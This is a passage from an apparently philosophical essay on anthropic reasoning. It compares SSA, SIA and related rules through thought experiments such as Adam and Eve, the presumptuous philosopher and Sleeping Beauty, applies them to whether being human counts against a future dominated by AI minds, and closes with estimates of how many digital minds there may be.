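A human is in some ways like the astronomer, because the AI-majority future contains as many humans as the human-only one, just as every civilisation contains one astronomer. The additional AI minds are like additional citizens. This suggests that a human should keep her 90%. However, the astronomer's answer depends on both kinds of civilisation existing. If only one civilisation existed and its size were unknown, an astronomer who used SSA with all citizens in her reference class would favour the hypothesis that it was small, because one astronomer is a larger share of a small population.

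Garriga and Vilenkin reply to the Jovian example that typicality need not count against theory A, because a higher prior can make up for the lower likelihood. They show this with SIA, which restores the odds as it does for the two futures. However, they call SIA controversial and adopt it only for the sake of argument. Their reply therefore defends typicality against the charge of absurdity without defending the conclusion that Jovians, or AI minds, are improbable.

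*Prediction and typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) argues that we may well not be typical and that assuming we are could give wrong results, but that the question of typicality is unavoidable in a theory with many copies of us. In later work, Srednicki and Hartle proposed testing each theory together with an explicit assumption, which they call a xerographic distribution, about which of its observers we are likely to be.

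Applied to the two futures, this approach treats being human as evidence about the assumption that you are typical of all minds, as well as about the future. Suppose you think it equally probable that you should reason as a random pick from all minds or from humans only. The 90% for the AI-majority future then splits into two halves of 45%. Being human reduces the half that assumes a random pick from all minds to about 0.04%, but leaves the other half and the 10% for the human-only future unchanged. After dividing by the total, the probability of the AI-majority future is about 82%. Being human has counted mostly against the assumption that you are typical of all minds. A person who is certain of that assumption cannot become less confident in it, so their probability for the AI-majority future must fall to 0.9%.

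### Conditioning on everything except who one is

The statistician Radford Neal rejects both SSA and SIA in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning*. His rule, full non-indexical conditioning, uses everything you remember as evidence but leaves out the fact that the memories are yours. You ask how probable it is, on each hypothesis, that someone with exactly those memories exists.

He illustrates the rule with an experiment in which you are one of between 1 and 20 subjects. You begin by giving each possible number a probability of 5%. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you knew only that some subject got that sequence, the probability of 20 subjects would rise to 6.9%. But you also know that this subject has your hair colour, went to a school like yours and shares your opinion of rice pudding. The chance that any given subject fits the whole description is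 tiny, so the chance that someone fits it is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects. The probability of 20 subjects therefore rises to 9.5%. You would get the same answer from the fact that the experimenters recruited you in particular, so a detailed enough description of you can replace the word "I" in the calculation.

The same method applies to the two futures. Each contains 100 billion humans, and each human has the same tiny chance of having your memories. If no AI mind could remember your human life, the probability that someone with your memories exists is the same in both futures, so the probability of the AI-majority future stays at 90%. Neal relies on one person's memories, while Hartle and Srednicki use the shared data of all human science, but the number of AI minds is irrelevant in both approaches.

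Neal thinks that anyone who uses SSA without SIA in effect adds something to her evidence beyond her memories, as if each person had a unique essence and knew her own. He prefers to ignore such essences unless doing so leads to implausible results. A defender of SSA might answer that knowing which person you are is ordinary knowledge and requires no essence. Garriga and Vilenkin's astronomer seems to have this kind of knowledge, though Neal could reply that her memories of being an astronomer are all the evidence she needs.

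His rule also stops working in a sufficiently large universe, where someone with your memories exists whichever theory is true, so those memories don't favour any theory. Neal estimates that human brains could hold at least 10³⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ different sets of memories, whereas the observable universe would hold only about 10⁴² observers over its history even if every star had a populated planet. The problem arises only in universes vastly larger than the part we can see. Neal mostly sets these aside, but some cosmologists take an infinite universe seriously. In smaller universes, his rule gives the same results as SSA and SIA combined, so it also favours theories on which more people could have had your memories.

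### Olum's missing galactic civilisation

Nobody has yet observed an AI-majority future, so a person surprised to be human can doubt that it will happen. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum considers minds whose existence is harder to doubt, because on his account they already exist. Inflation, the leading theory of the early universe, generally implies that the universe is infinite. Somewhere in it, civilisations billions of years older than ours have had time to spread across their galaxies.

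Olum estimates that a civilisation filling a galaxy like ours would contain 10¹⁹ individuals, a billion times our population. This assumes that the galaxy has about 10¹¹ stars, that 1% of them have suitable planets, and that each planet has about as many people as the Earth, or 10¹⁰. Even if 90% of present civilisations are small and 10% fill a galaxy, as he assumes, only about one individual in a hundred million lives in a small one. That fraction would be lower still if a few civilisations spread to millions of other galaxies, or used most of the energy of their stars. If we are typical, we should therefore expect to belong to a galactic civilisation, but we observe that we do not.

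He considers several ways out:

- We could treat ourselves as a typical civilisation instead of as typical individuals. Olum compares this to joining an experiment in which half the groups have 10 people and half have 1,000. You should expect to be in a large group, even if you will discuss the question with the rest of your group.
- Members of galactic civilisations may have solved the puzzle long ago and no longer think about it. But then we would also have to leave out civilisations that have already discovered a particle when we ask why we have failed to find it, and our failure would no longer be evidence about the particle.
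- Advanced civilisations may consist of minds too different from ours to count. Olum replies that some would probably colonise their galaxies without changing so much. It would take only more than about one in a billion to restore the problem.
- Nearly all civilisations may die out or stay small. He finds it hard to believe that only one in a billion escapes this fate, and the doomsday argument gives no reason why they should fail.
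- We might belong to a galactic civilisation without knowing it. But civilisations that stay united would expand faster than those that leave isolated colonies behind, and would still contain most individuals.

He thinks the most reasonable explanation, though still something of a stretch, is that many obstacles combine. If only a tenth of civilisations survive nuclear war, a tenth of those survive some later technology, and so on through nine obstacles, one in a billion becomes galactic.

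Olum says that one must reject a theory whose predictions fail at the level of one in a billion. This can't be right as a general rule, because whoever wins a fair lottery with a billion tickets had only that chance of winning. An improbable observation counts against a theory only if some alternative makes it more probable. Olum lists several alternatives himself, and for someone who reasons by SSA, they don't have to be very plausible. If you give a 1% probability to the idea that unknown obstacles prevent all galactic civilisations, you should end up favouring it by about a million to one, because it makes finding yourself in a small civilisation certain, instead of a one in a hundred million chance. A 1% doubt about whether typicality applies at all would grow in the same way. Olum judges these alternatives by whether they are hard to believe, but they only need to be more probable than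 one in a hundred million.

Under SIA, which Olum himself has defended, finding yourself in a small civilisation would not be evidence against galactic ones, as long as the theories with and without galactic civilisations contain the same number of small ones. Being human is not evidence against AI minds for the same reason.

A low likelihood can still be a warning when nobody has thought of a better hypothesis. Baras argues that we may be justified in doubting a belief because we expect a good alternative to turn up, and that standard Bayesian calculations handle this badly because they need a prior for every hypothesis from the start. Olum's conflict could be such a warning. The warning would be weaker in the case of the two futures, where the probability is one in 1,001 and the obvious rival hypothesis is already under consideration.

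### Minds that do not exist yet

The future AI minds don't exist yet, an obvious reason to say that nobody alive now could have been one of them. They also cannot cause anything that happens today, so it may seem that they cannot affect what we should expect to find. Leslie replies with a story, quoted by Pereira, in which an experimenter plans to give emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand other people in a later century. You have an emerald but do not know which century you live in.

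The sensible bet for someone with an emerald is that this is the later century. You might bet on the earlier one, reasoning that the five thousand would not be alive yet if this were the earlier century, so you could not be one of them. But if everyone with an emerald bet that way, three people would win and five thousand would lose. Bostrom answers the worry about causes, in a passage Pereira also quotes, by saying that remote observers can be relevant to a person's beliefs without physically affecting her surroundings.

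Leslie's story defeats the claim that future people are irrelevant just because they are in the future. It does not settle the question about AI minds, because the experimenter is certain to hand out both sets of emeralds. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether the five thousand receive theirs, and that you know you are one of the first three. If all three of you bet the same way on the coin, you all win or all lose, so counting winners no longer shows which bet is sensible. This is much closer to the position of humans who wonder whether AI minds will follow them.

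Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the emerald case does not need observers. If one group has three green balls and another has five thousand, and you have one of the balls but don't know where it came from, you would naturally give a probability of 5,000/5,003 that it came from the larger group, just as you would for the people with emeralds. Burock concludes that people have mistaken the general problem of how to reason about something that reached us by an unknown process for a special problem about observers.

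He uses an example about wolves to show how much the selection process matters. If a forest contains a pack of five and a pack of ten, and you spot a wolf at random, it is twice as likely to come from the larger pack as from the smaller one. But if there is only one pack, equally likely to have five wolves or ten, and someone was always going to show you a wolf, you learn nothing about the pack's size from seeing one.

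Another of Burock's examples closely resembles the two futures. God tosses a coin and creates one red ball on heads, or one red ball and a million blue ones on tails. You wake with a red ball in your hand. If someone picked it at random from the balls that exist, getting a red ball is a million times more probable on heads. If someone was always going to give you the red one, it is no evidence either way. If the red ball stands for humanity and the blue ones for AI minds, the same choice of assumption separates Pereira from Hartle and Srednicki. One could investigate who put the ball in your hand, but no one handed out minds, so there is no process to investigate. Burock thinks defenders of anthropic reasoning must therefore either admit that they regard observers as metaphysically special or stop giving them special treatment.

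### Questions asked after the answer

Bousso defends typicality but says people may not use it to frame a question after making an observation so that the observation looks surprising. Wherever physicists find an electron, for example, the probability of finding it at that exact spot was tiny, but nobody would have asked about that spot beforehand. Similarly, most intelligent beings in the visible universe may not have ten fingers, but he would not find it troubling if we were unusual in a respect we have already measured.

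An example from Neal shows why some such rule is necessary. Suppose you are the last living speaker of your native language, which few people have ever spoken, and you treat yourself as a random pick from all humans. Your belonging to that small group would be more probable if few humans ever lived, so you could conclude that humanity will soon die out. Almost anyone could reach a similar conclusion by choosing a small enough group they belong to.

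The question "Am I human or AI?" might seem to break Bousso's rule, because the people who ask it already know the answer and have chosen the one division of minds that puts them in a small minority. Bousso would probably reply that he asks about something we don't know, which is how far through the whole series of intelligent observers we come. But the known and unknown parts are much the same in each case. We know how many fingers we have but not what share of intelligent beings have ten. Similarly, we know roughly how many humans came before us but not how many minds will follow. In the AI-majority future, the humans and the first 0.1% of minds are also nearly the same individuals, so it would be odd if the argument's legitimacy depended on whether we call them "early" or "human".

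A better test is whether someone could have asked the question without knowing the answer. An AI mind could ask whether it is biological or artificial as easily as a human could, and each would understand the other's answer. Few people would think of dividing all humans into speakers of one dying language and everyone else unless they spoke that language. People also took the human-only future seriously long before anyone used anthropic reasoning to argue for it, so it was not invented to fit the evidence. By contrast, a plot to make Ann win the lottery would usually occur to us only after she had won. Horwich also rejects the common view that a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from fitting one already known. If he is right, it does not matter that we knew we were human before we compared the two futures.

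The question therefore seems to pass Bousso's test, but passing it does not establish how likely the answer is. Garriga and Vilenkin explain how a physicist can treat a known quantity as if it were still unknown. To explain the observed strength of dark energy, they widen the reference class to include observers who measured other values, and their theory then gives the proportion who would see our value. A human who wants to explain why she is human would likewise have to widen her class to include AI minds, but Pereira and his critics dispute whether AI minds belong in it.

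## Thought experiments that test the rules

SSA and SIA disagree about whether your own existence is evidence. No observation can settle this, because both are rules for interpreting observations. Philosophers therefore compare them on invented cases where the right answer seems obvious, and each rule gives some answers that are hard to believe.

### Adam and Eve

In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, another chapter of his book, Bostrom imagines that Adam and Eve are the only people so far. They know that if Eve has a child, they will have to leave Eden and will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry. If Eve conceives, they will have been the first two of billions of people, which is extremely improbable under SSA. If she doesn't, they were certain to be the first two. Based on biology alone, her chance of conceiving is about one half, but SSA reduces it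 to less than one in a billion.

In another version, Adam wants to avoid hunting, so he and Eve resolve to have a child, which they can be sure of doing, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Normally the chance of such a deer is one in ten thousand. If the deer comes, they will be the only two people ever to live. If having a child would instead make them the first two of two billion, then under SSA their early position is a billion times more probable if the deer comes. This turns odds of 9,999 to one against the deer into about 100,000 to one in its favour, so Adam can expect it to come. Under SIA, the chance stays at one in ten thousand, because two people are in Adam and Eve's position whether or not the deer comes.

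Bostrom accepts that SSA gives Adam this expectation but denies that it gives him magical powers. Adam's resolution would be a sign that a deer was coming, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain without causing it. We know that billions of people came after him, so if he had tried the trick, it would almost certainly have failed. Adam doesn't know that we will exist, so he can't reason this way. He would be rational but mistaken, like the Cro-Magnon who predicted an early end for his species.

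*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* replies that Adam's confidence would be unreasonable whether or not he turned out to be wrong. We would reject a theory on which people who feel lucky should give a coin a 90% chance of landing heads, because nobody should be that confident, however the coins landed. This seems to be the better diagnosis. Bostrom's answer shows that a good rule can mislead people in unusual positions, but the case was meant to test whether SSA is a good rule.

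The astronomer Milan Ćirković defends SSA differently. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, he argues that even if the future could influence the past, this would be paradoxical only if someone could use the influence to prevent its own cause, like a time traveller who kills his grandfather. Nobody can do that here. He later suggested that Adam should expect never to carry out such a plan. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* responds with a case that is harder to answer in these ways. A device will destroy the world if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. If humanity faces few other threats and would otherwise have a vast future, someone who rejects SIA should expect the generator to pick 47.

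### A laboratory and a coin

In an example closer to the question about AI, a laboratory will toss a fair coin tomorrow. If it lands tails, the laboratory will create 100 trillion AI minds, and if it lands heads, nobody will ever create any. Either way, 100 billion humans will live. If your reference class includes all minds, being human is 1,001 times as probable on heads as on tails, so SSA gives heads a probability of 99.9%. SIA gives 50%, as does SSA with a humans-only class.

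This is the same argument as the one against the AI-majority future, except that the prior is 50% instead of 90%. Anyone who accepts the drop in probability from 90% to 0.9% should therefore be almost certain about the coin, and finding that certainty absurd is a reason to reject the drop. The problem is easier to see with the coin because everybody knows its chance of landing heads, whereas the 90% is a forecaster's judgement, so a large revision to it looks less strange.

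In the closest case in Bostrom's chapter, a man named Joe is alone in the cosmos so far. He builds a quantum device that produces a random digit and connects it to a machine that will make ten thousand clones of him unless the digit is zero. According to physics, the digit has a 10% chance of being zero, but under SSA Joe should be about 99.9% sure that it will be.

This seems to violate the principle that if you know the chance of an event, your confidence that it will happen should match that chance. But the principle has an exception for people with special information about the outcome, and Bostrom says that Joe has some because he knows his own place among observers. Physical chances summarise facts about the world, and these do not include the fact that Joe is this observer rather than another. Bostrom still finds the result deeply counterintuitive. Carlsmith uses a similar example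 with a coin. He thinks extreme confidence about a fair coin that nobody has yet tossed is worse than the extreme confidence about physics that SIA can produce.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* offers a reason the result seems wrong. We can be confident that Caesar crossed the Rubicon because his crossing explains things we observe now. A future event cannot explain what we have already observed, so its consequences should not affect how probable we think it is. To keep the 99.9%, a believer in SSA has to treat being human as evidence of how the coin will land.

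Leslie would not apply this reasoning to the coin, because he doubts that it works when the future is not yet settled. The argument about AI would then apply mainly to facts that are already fixed but unknown, such as whether the laws of physics make AI minds too expensive to run in large numbers. Bostrom rejects this limit and adds that we can still judge SSA by what it would imply in a deterministic world.

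If SSA is right, people might even seem able to prevent disasters by promising to create AI minds. Bostrom imagines a world government that learns of a 90% chance that a burst of gamma rays will damage human settlements. It resolves that, if the burst happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans many times over. Suppose it instead promised to create a thousand AI minds for every human who ever lives. Under SSA, the chance of the burst would then fall from 90% to 0.9%, even though nothing done on Earth could affect the stars.

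Bostrom answers that the ability to adopt such a plan is not an ability to prevent the burst. He also says that people who accept SSA should think it extremely unlikely that anyone will ever carry out the plan. If someone did, either a remarkable coincidence would occur or we would turn out to be among the very first of an enormous number of observers. But this doesn't settle what a government in that position should do. Carlsmith points out that people who accept SSA would pay for the chance to make such a resolution if they also follow evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever action would be the best news.

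### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA also gives an extreme answer about the laboratory if we change what you know. Suppose you wake in the dark some time after the coin toss and don't know whether you are a human or an AI. Then a voice tells you that you are human. The table shows the probability you should assign to heads before and after you hear the voice.

| What you know | SSA with all minds in the class | SIA |
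|---|---|---|
| You exist | 50% | 0.1% |
| You exist and are human | 99.9% | 50% |

SSA and SIA each make you almost certain, but at different stages. Carlsmith shows this with people in red and blue jackets, and argues that many of the best-known objections to the two rules are versions of these two stages.

The main objection to SIA concerns someone who still doesn't know which observer she is. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković imagine that physicists in 2100 have narrowed their search to two theories, which seem equally likely. Under one, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and under the other it contains a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers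 is already about a trillion times more likely. Bostrom and Ćirković regard this conclusion as close to a refutation of SIA.

Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories started out equally likely, but suggests that theories of larger universes should start out less likely. He compares them to the promise of a stranger who asks you for a dollar and says he will return ten tomorrow. You would refuse even if he promised ten million, so your trust in him must fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises. Bostrom and Ćirković reply that scientists prefer theories with few independent assumptions, not theories with little matter, and that cosmologists readily consider an infinite universe.

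In a second pair of theories, the universe is the same size but one theory has a trillion times as many observers, so a penalty for size can't help. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against the physicists' one thousand on the result of an experiment, and loses. The experiment had only a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, but she began at a trillion to one against the physicists' theory, so she still gives it only about one chance in a million. She accepts the same bet on a repeat of the experiment. A prior that penalised theories for having more observers would stop her, but it would also cancel SIA and bring back the doomsday argument.

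Carlsmith thinks SIA's supporters may have to accept the philosopher's conclusion, but he also thinks nobody should be certain of SIA. Someone who gives SIA a 90% chance and SSA a 10% chance might still give the theory with fewer observers a probability of about 10% once the physical evidence favours that theory. He also thinks it is a little unfair to imagine the philosopher losing her bets, because if SIA is right, her losses are as improbable as a friend winning the lottery twice in a row.

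*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that her reasoning is sound. In its example, there are a vast number of eggs, each of which would hatch into a different person, and either all of them hatch or only a few million do. If you find that you have hatched, you seem to have excellent evidence that they all did. This is persuasive about eggs, but your egg exists on both hypotheses, whether or not it hatches. Leslie objected to SIA because nobody waits around for a chance to exist, and the example assumes that people do something very similar.

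SSA can be just as presumptuous. In an example from the same paper, archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people lived who were just like us. A philosopher who accepts SSA tells them that their data must be wrong, because if so many people had lived before us, we would probably have been among them.

The presumptuous philosopher matters less to the question about AI than to the debate over SIA in general. In Carlsmith's version of the example, Earth is at the centre of a sphere of space under both theories, but one theory has a larger sphere with more observers. The extra observers can all tell that they are not at the centre. SIA does not favour the larger sphere, because it counts only observers in your situation, and you know you are not one of the extra ones. If the reference class includes all the observers, SSA implies extreme confidence that the sphere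 is small.

AI minds that know they are artificial are like the observers far from the centre. If two theories of physics imply the same number of people in our situation, SIA favours neither, even if one allows computers to support far more of these AI minds. The philosopher's reasoning may still be a reason to distrust SIA, but SIA would make someone confident of an AI-majority future in this way only if some of the AI minds could not tell they were artificial.

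### Infinite populations

If SIA favours theories in proportion to how many people they put in your situation, it seems to favour an infinite universe infinitely strongly. Ćirković points out that once one theory of an infinite universe fits the data, SIA rules out all the finite ones. Carlsmith accepts that this is a problem, since a finite universe is still a serious scientific possibility.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* goes further and says that SIA strongly supports the idea that every possible person exists. It treats this as tolerable, partly because some people hold similar views for other reasons. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, held that every possible world is as real as ours. But this is a lot for a rule about self-locating beliefs to imply, and someone who wants only to keep the 90% may prefer a way to do it that requires accepting less.

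Even finite numbers can cause problems. Suppose someone proposes that hidden realms exist alongside ours, full of people who have exactly your experiences. You might give this a tiny prior, but they can always add more people to the hypothesis to offset it. Carlsmith compares this to a known difficulty in ethics, where a stranger can promise to save so many lives that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to outweigh everything else.

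SSA has its own problems with infinity. Once you have narrowed down your location to some finite group, SSA makes you certain that the universe is finite, because any finite group is a zero fraction of an infinite reference class. It is also hard to use SSA to compare two infinite universes. In Carlsmith's example, God tosses a coin and creates an infinite line of people. On heads, one person in every million has a red jacket, and on tails everyone does. If you have a red jacket, you would naturally favour tails, but infinitely many people have red jackets either way, so both SSA and SIA leave you dividing infinity by infinity or comparing one infinity with another.

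The same difficulty affects the figure of 1/1,001. If infinitely many planets each produce a thousand AI minds for every human, there are infinitely many of both, and one could pair them off with nobody left over. Humans are one in 1,001 only if one counts in a particular way, for example within a sphere that grows without limit around some point. But the share of humans may never approach a fixed value as the sphere grows, and moving the same minds to different places could change the result. So in an infinite universe, the argument needs a rule for counting as well as a reference class. Carlsmith does not take these problems as decisive against either assumption, because infinity causes similar trouble for ethics and for theories of rational choice.

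### Sleeping Beauty

SSA and SIA also bear on a puzzle about a single person, Beauty, which the philosopher Adam Elga set out. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and researchers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. What probability should she then give to the coin having landed heads?

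Some philosophers, known as halfers, answer one half. On Sunday she gave heads a probability of one half, and she knew she would wake up whatever happened, so she seems to have learned nothing. Thirders answer one third, because if the researchers ran the experiment many times, only about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

Cian Dorr supports the thirders with a variation in which Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands. If it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, she hears a bell after an hour or so. Before then, she should give each of the four combinations of day and coin a probability of one quarter. If no bell rings, she can rule out Tuesday and heads. The other three combinations are equally likely, so the probability of heads falls to one third. Her situation now seems the same as in the original puzzle, except that there she would not have woken on Tuesday if the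 coin had landed heads. Carlsmith finds it hard to see why that difference should matter.

SIA gives heads a probability of a third if one counts observer-moments, because tails produces twice as many wakings. If one counts whole people, it gives a half, because there is only one Beauty either way. SSA gives a half if the reference class contains only Beauty's wakings, because every member of the class is in her situation whether the coin lands heads or tails. If the class also contains a million other observer-moments, such as those of chimpanzees in a jungle, Beauty's share of it nearly doubles on tails, and SSA gives close to a third. Philosophers who agree about Beauty can therefore still disagree about whether being human is evidence against a future of mostly artificial minds.

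Halfers also disagree about what Beauty should think if she learns that it is Monday. If she started by assigning a probability of a half to heads and a quarter to each day on tails, ruling out Tuesday raises heads to two thirds. The researchers could delay the toss until Monday night without affecting this reasoning, so she would be two-thirds sure that a fair coin is about to land heads. Other philosophers, including Joseph Halpern and Christopher Meacham, defend views on which she stays at a half both before and after she learns the day. Carlsmith objects that they ignore evidence that ordinary probability theory requires them to use.

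Changing the number of times Beauty wakes turns her puzzle into the laboratory coin case. Suppose she wakes once on heads and 1,001 times on tails. On learning that it is the first day, a halfer of the first kind becomes 99.9% sure of heads, while a thirder returns to 50%. But before learning the day, the thirder is 99.9% sure of tails, much like the presumptuous philosopher. Carlsmith therefore doubts that anyone will find a rule that avoids all the strange results. The plausible answers to Beauty's original puzzle already lead to them, and larger numbers only make them easier to notice.

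Beauty is unsure which awakening she is in, but a human was never unsure whether she was one of the AI minds. A thirder or a halfer might therefore decline to apply the same answer to the two futures.

### Whether SIA's rivals can avoid these results

Carlsmith prefers SIA to SSA because he thinks SSA is about as presumptuous, has stranger implications in cases involving coins and boulders, and depends on reference classes that nobody can explain. He adds that SSA favours solipsism, as Page's example showed.

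He also uses an example from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who once defended SIA. God creates ten people in the dark, one with a red jacket and nine with blue ones, then tosses a fair coin. On heads he kills the people with blue jackets, and on tails he kills the one with a red jacket. If you know that you have survived, both SSA and SIA give a 10% chance that your jacket is red and the coin landed heads. Now suppose that God creates only the survivors, so that heads produces one person with a red jacket and tails produces nine with blue ones. SIA still gives 10%, but SSA gives 50%. It seems odd that the probability should depend on whether the other people died or never lived.

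*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* goes further, arguing that every view except SIA must accept the doomsday argument and the advice to Adam. If a world with more people is no more likely to contain you, and a world with few people guarantees that you come early, then learning that you came early must be evidence for a world with few people. To avoid the objection that Adam could never have been anyone else, the paper describes an Adam who doesn't yet know who he is. He thinks it equally likely that the first human will have no descendants and that there will be 10 billion people in all. When a voice tells him that he is the first human, he becomes almost certain, by this reasoning, that he will have no descendants. If God then promises him a wife and billions of children unless 20 coins all land heads, Adam should expect 20 heads, at odds of nearly 10,000 to one.

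He can't avoid this by refusing to change his mind when he hears the voice. If he had learned that he was the five-billionth human, he would have become certain that the world had many people. The paper points out that if learning he came late would raise his probability for a large population, learning he came early must lower it. Otherwise he could expect to become more confident of a large population, so he should have been more confident already.

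This argument is strong for the ignorant Adam, who had probabilities for his own position before he heard the voice, but weaker for people who have always known theirs. Neal's rule also avoids the doomsday argument in all but the largest universes, without assuming that existence is evidence. A person could accept the rule without accepting Leslie's waiting souls, although it usually agrees with SIA and could be called SIA under another name.

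The claim also does not automatically apply to AI minds, because the paper allows that future beings might be too different from us to belong in our reference class. Someone who rejects SIA and excludes AI minds from the class could therefore accept everything the paper says about Adam and still keep her 90%.

Bostrom and Ćirković reject SIA because of the presumptuous philosopher, and SSA with a class of all observers because of Adam. They hope to avoid both sets of strange results with Bostrom's theory of observer-moments, in which the reference class can change with what a person knows. On that theory, a human can still assign 50% to each outcome of the laboratory's coin toss. Carlsmith objects that Bostrom seems to redraw the class just to get the answers he wants. He also objects that if the class contains only people who know they have red jackets, a person can't learn anything from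 seeing that their own jacket is red.

Both sides rely on rules with serious problems, but those problems do not affect the argument about AI equally. Pereira's conclusion needs something like SSA with AI minds in the reference class, and that combination makes a human 99.9% sure about the laboratory's coin. Defenders of Pereira's argument can accept that result, and Bostrom says he has no further argument against anyone who does. The presumptuous philosopher and the problem of infinity are reasons to doubt SIA, but rejecting SIA does not commit anyone to the combination Pereira needs.

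### What to do instead of what to believe

Carlsmith explains that it is difficult to test these beliefs by offering people bets, because two people with the same beliefs can bet differently depending on how they count the choices they make at other awakenings. Suppose Beauty is a halfer, and each time she wakes, researchers offer her a bet that pays $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The odds match her belief, but she knows that on tails she will face the same choice twice and presumably choose the same way both times. If she cares about her total winnings, she should refuse. A thirder who reasons the same way will ask for $40 on heads against $10 on tails, as if she thought heads had only one chance in five.

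Armstrong gave up his earlier defence of SIA for reasons related to decisions like these. In his anthropic decision theory, you follow the policy you would have committed to before you had any evidence about your position, rather than updating on that evidence. The best policy depends on what you value.

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed tails. If she wants the largest total across all her wakings, she should pay up to 67 cents, because she wins twice on tails and loses only once on heads. If she wants the largest average per waking, she should pay only up to 50 cents, because the second win doesn't raise the average. She bets like a thirder in the first case and like a halfer in the second, but she gives the coin the same one-half chance of tails in both.

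The same calculation works for the two futures. Suppose every human, but no AI mind, can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the AI-majority future is real. All humans will make the same choice. The prior for that future is still 90%, and the table shows the most a human should be willing to pay for a ticket.

| What the human wants to maximise | Highest price for the ticket |
|---|---|
| The total winnings of all minds | 90 cents |
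| The average winnings of all humans | 90 cents |
| The average winnings of all minds, including AI minds | 0.9 cents |

The last figure is so low because, if the AI-majority future is real, the winnings of 100 billion humans are averaged over 100.1 trillion minds. If the human-only future is real, everyone loses the price of the ticket, so the average falls by the full amount. Someone who cares about this average therefore bets as though she had accepted Pereira's argument, while someone who cares about the total, or about the average for humans, bets as though she had rejected it. They don't disagree about any fact, so neither needs to find a mistake in the other's reasoning.

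This replaces the choice of reference class with a choice about whose welfare to average, if one averages at all. That choice is also open to dispute, but the dispute is of a familiar kind that people do not usually expect evidence to resolve.

Carlsmith thinks Armstrong's theory leaves the original question unanswered. Suppose someone tossed a coin to decide whether to poison your sandwich, and you have eaten it. You might refuse an even bet that it was poisoned, because you would have little use for the money if you won, but you would still think there was a 50% chance of poison. Similarly, a human who cares about the average for all minds might sell her ticket for a cent while believing it has a 90% chance of paying a dollar.

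## How AI minds should be counted, and what follows if they are not conscious

The running example assumes 100 trillion AI minds. Applying the argument to a real forecast requires a reason to expect a number like that and a way to decide what counts as one mind. The machines also have to be conscious, since SSA counts only observers.

### Where the large numbers come from

A computer can copy a program almost at once, while a human baby takes nine months to produce and many years to raise. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that building more hardware and filling it with copies will be profitable as long as digital minds earn more than their hardware costs. Population growth that would take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Owners might also delete each mind as soon as a better version came out, so a data centre of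 fixed size could run a very large number of short-lived minds over time.

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates how many minds the available energy could support. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If digital minds needed the same, 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run about 86 trillion at once. (Newberry gets 140 trillion because he divides by 12 watts instead of 20.) He puts the total for an Earth-bound civilisation at around 10¹⁸ digital lives over a million years, or ten million for every human in the running example. At that ratio, SSA would reduce the 90% to about one in a million.

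Newberry's headline figure of 10³⁰ future lives is an expected number, the average across possible futures, each weighted by its probability. A small chance of settling the galaxy is enough to make this average huge, so the figure does not mean that a vast future is likely.

Even when SSA makes an AI majority very unlikely, the expected number of AI minds can remain large. In the running example, that number starts at 90 trillion. SSA cuts the probability of the AI-majority future to 0.9%, which still leaves an expected 890 billion AI minds, about nine for each human. Making the AI population a billion times larger would hardly change the expected number, because the probability of that future would fall about as fast as its population grew. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore think an AI majority very unlikely and still have reason to plan for one, if she cares about expected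 numbers. Newberry similarly argues that the doomsday argument implies an infinite expected number of people.

Shiller (2026) gives more detailed estimates for the next few decades in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He considers possible uses of digital minds, including virtual friends, robot assistants, researchers and characters in simulated worlds. For each use, he estimates when a workable product will appear and how many people will adopt it, then adds up the results.

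| Year | Median | Mean | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 42.5 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12.1 billion | 91.3 billion |

The mean for 2050 is nine times the median because a few unlikely scenarios include very large numbers of digital minds. In these scenarios, companies replace office workers with digital minds or run large simulated societies. The high estimate is based on every use reaching the top of its range at the same time.

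Even 1.3 billion is fewer than the number of people alive today, so Shiller's median is far short of an AI majority. Reaching 100 trillion minds in total would take about 75,000 years if owners replaced all 1.3 billion once a year, and about 200 years if they replaced them every day. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how long a digital mind lasts, and on whether its replacement is a new mind or a continuation of the old one.

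In his second method, Shiller estimates the total computing power of the world's AI chips, the share that will run digital minds and the amount each mind needs. In his moderate scenario for 2050, one ten-thousandth of the total would support 2.3 billion minds if each needed as much computing power as a small language model, but only about 3 million if each needed as much as a human brain. He thinks consumer demand is more likely than computing power to limit the number of digital minds.

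Shiller counts a system as a digital mind if it has enough of certain observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to learn and general intelligence. He does not require it to be conscious. His figures are therefore not forecasts of the number of conscious AI minds, which is what the anthropic argument depends on.

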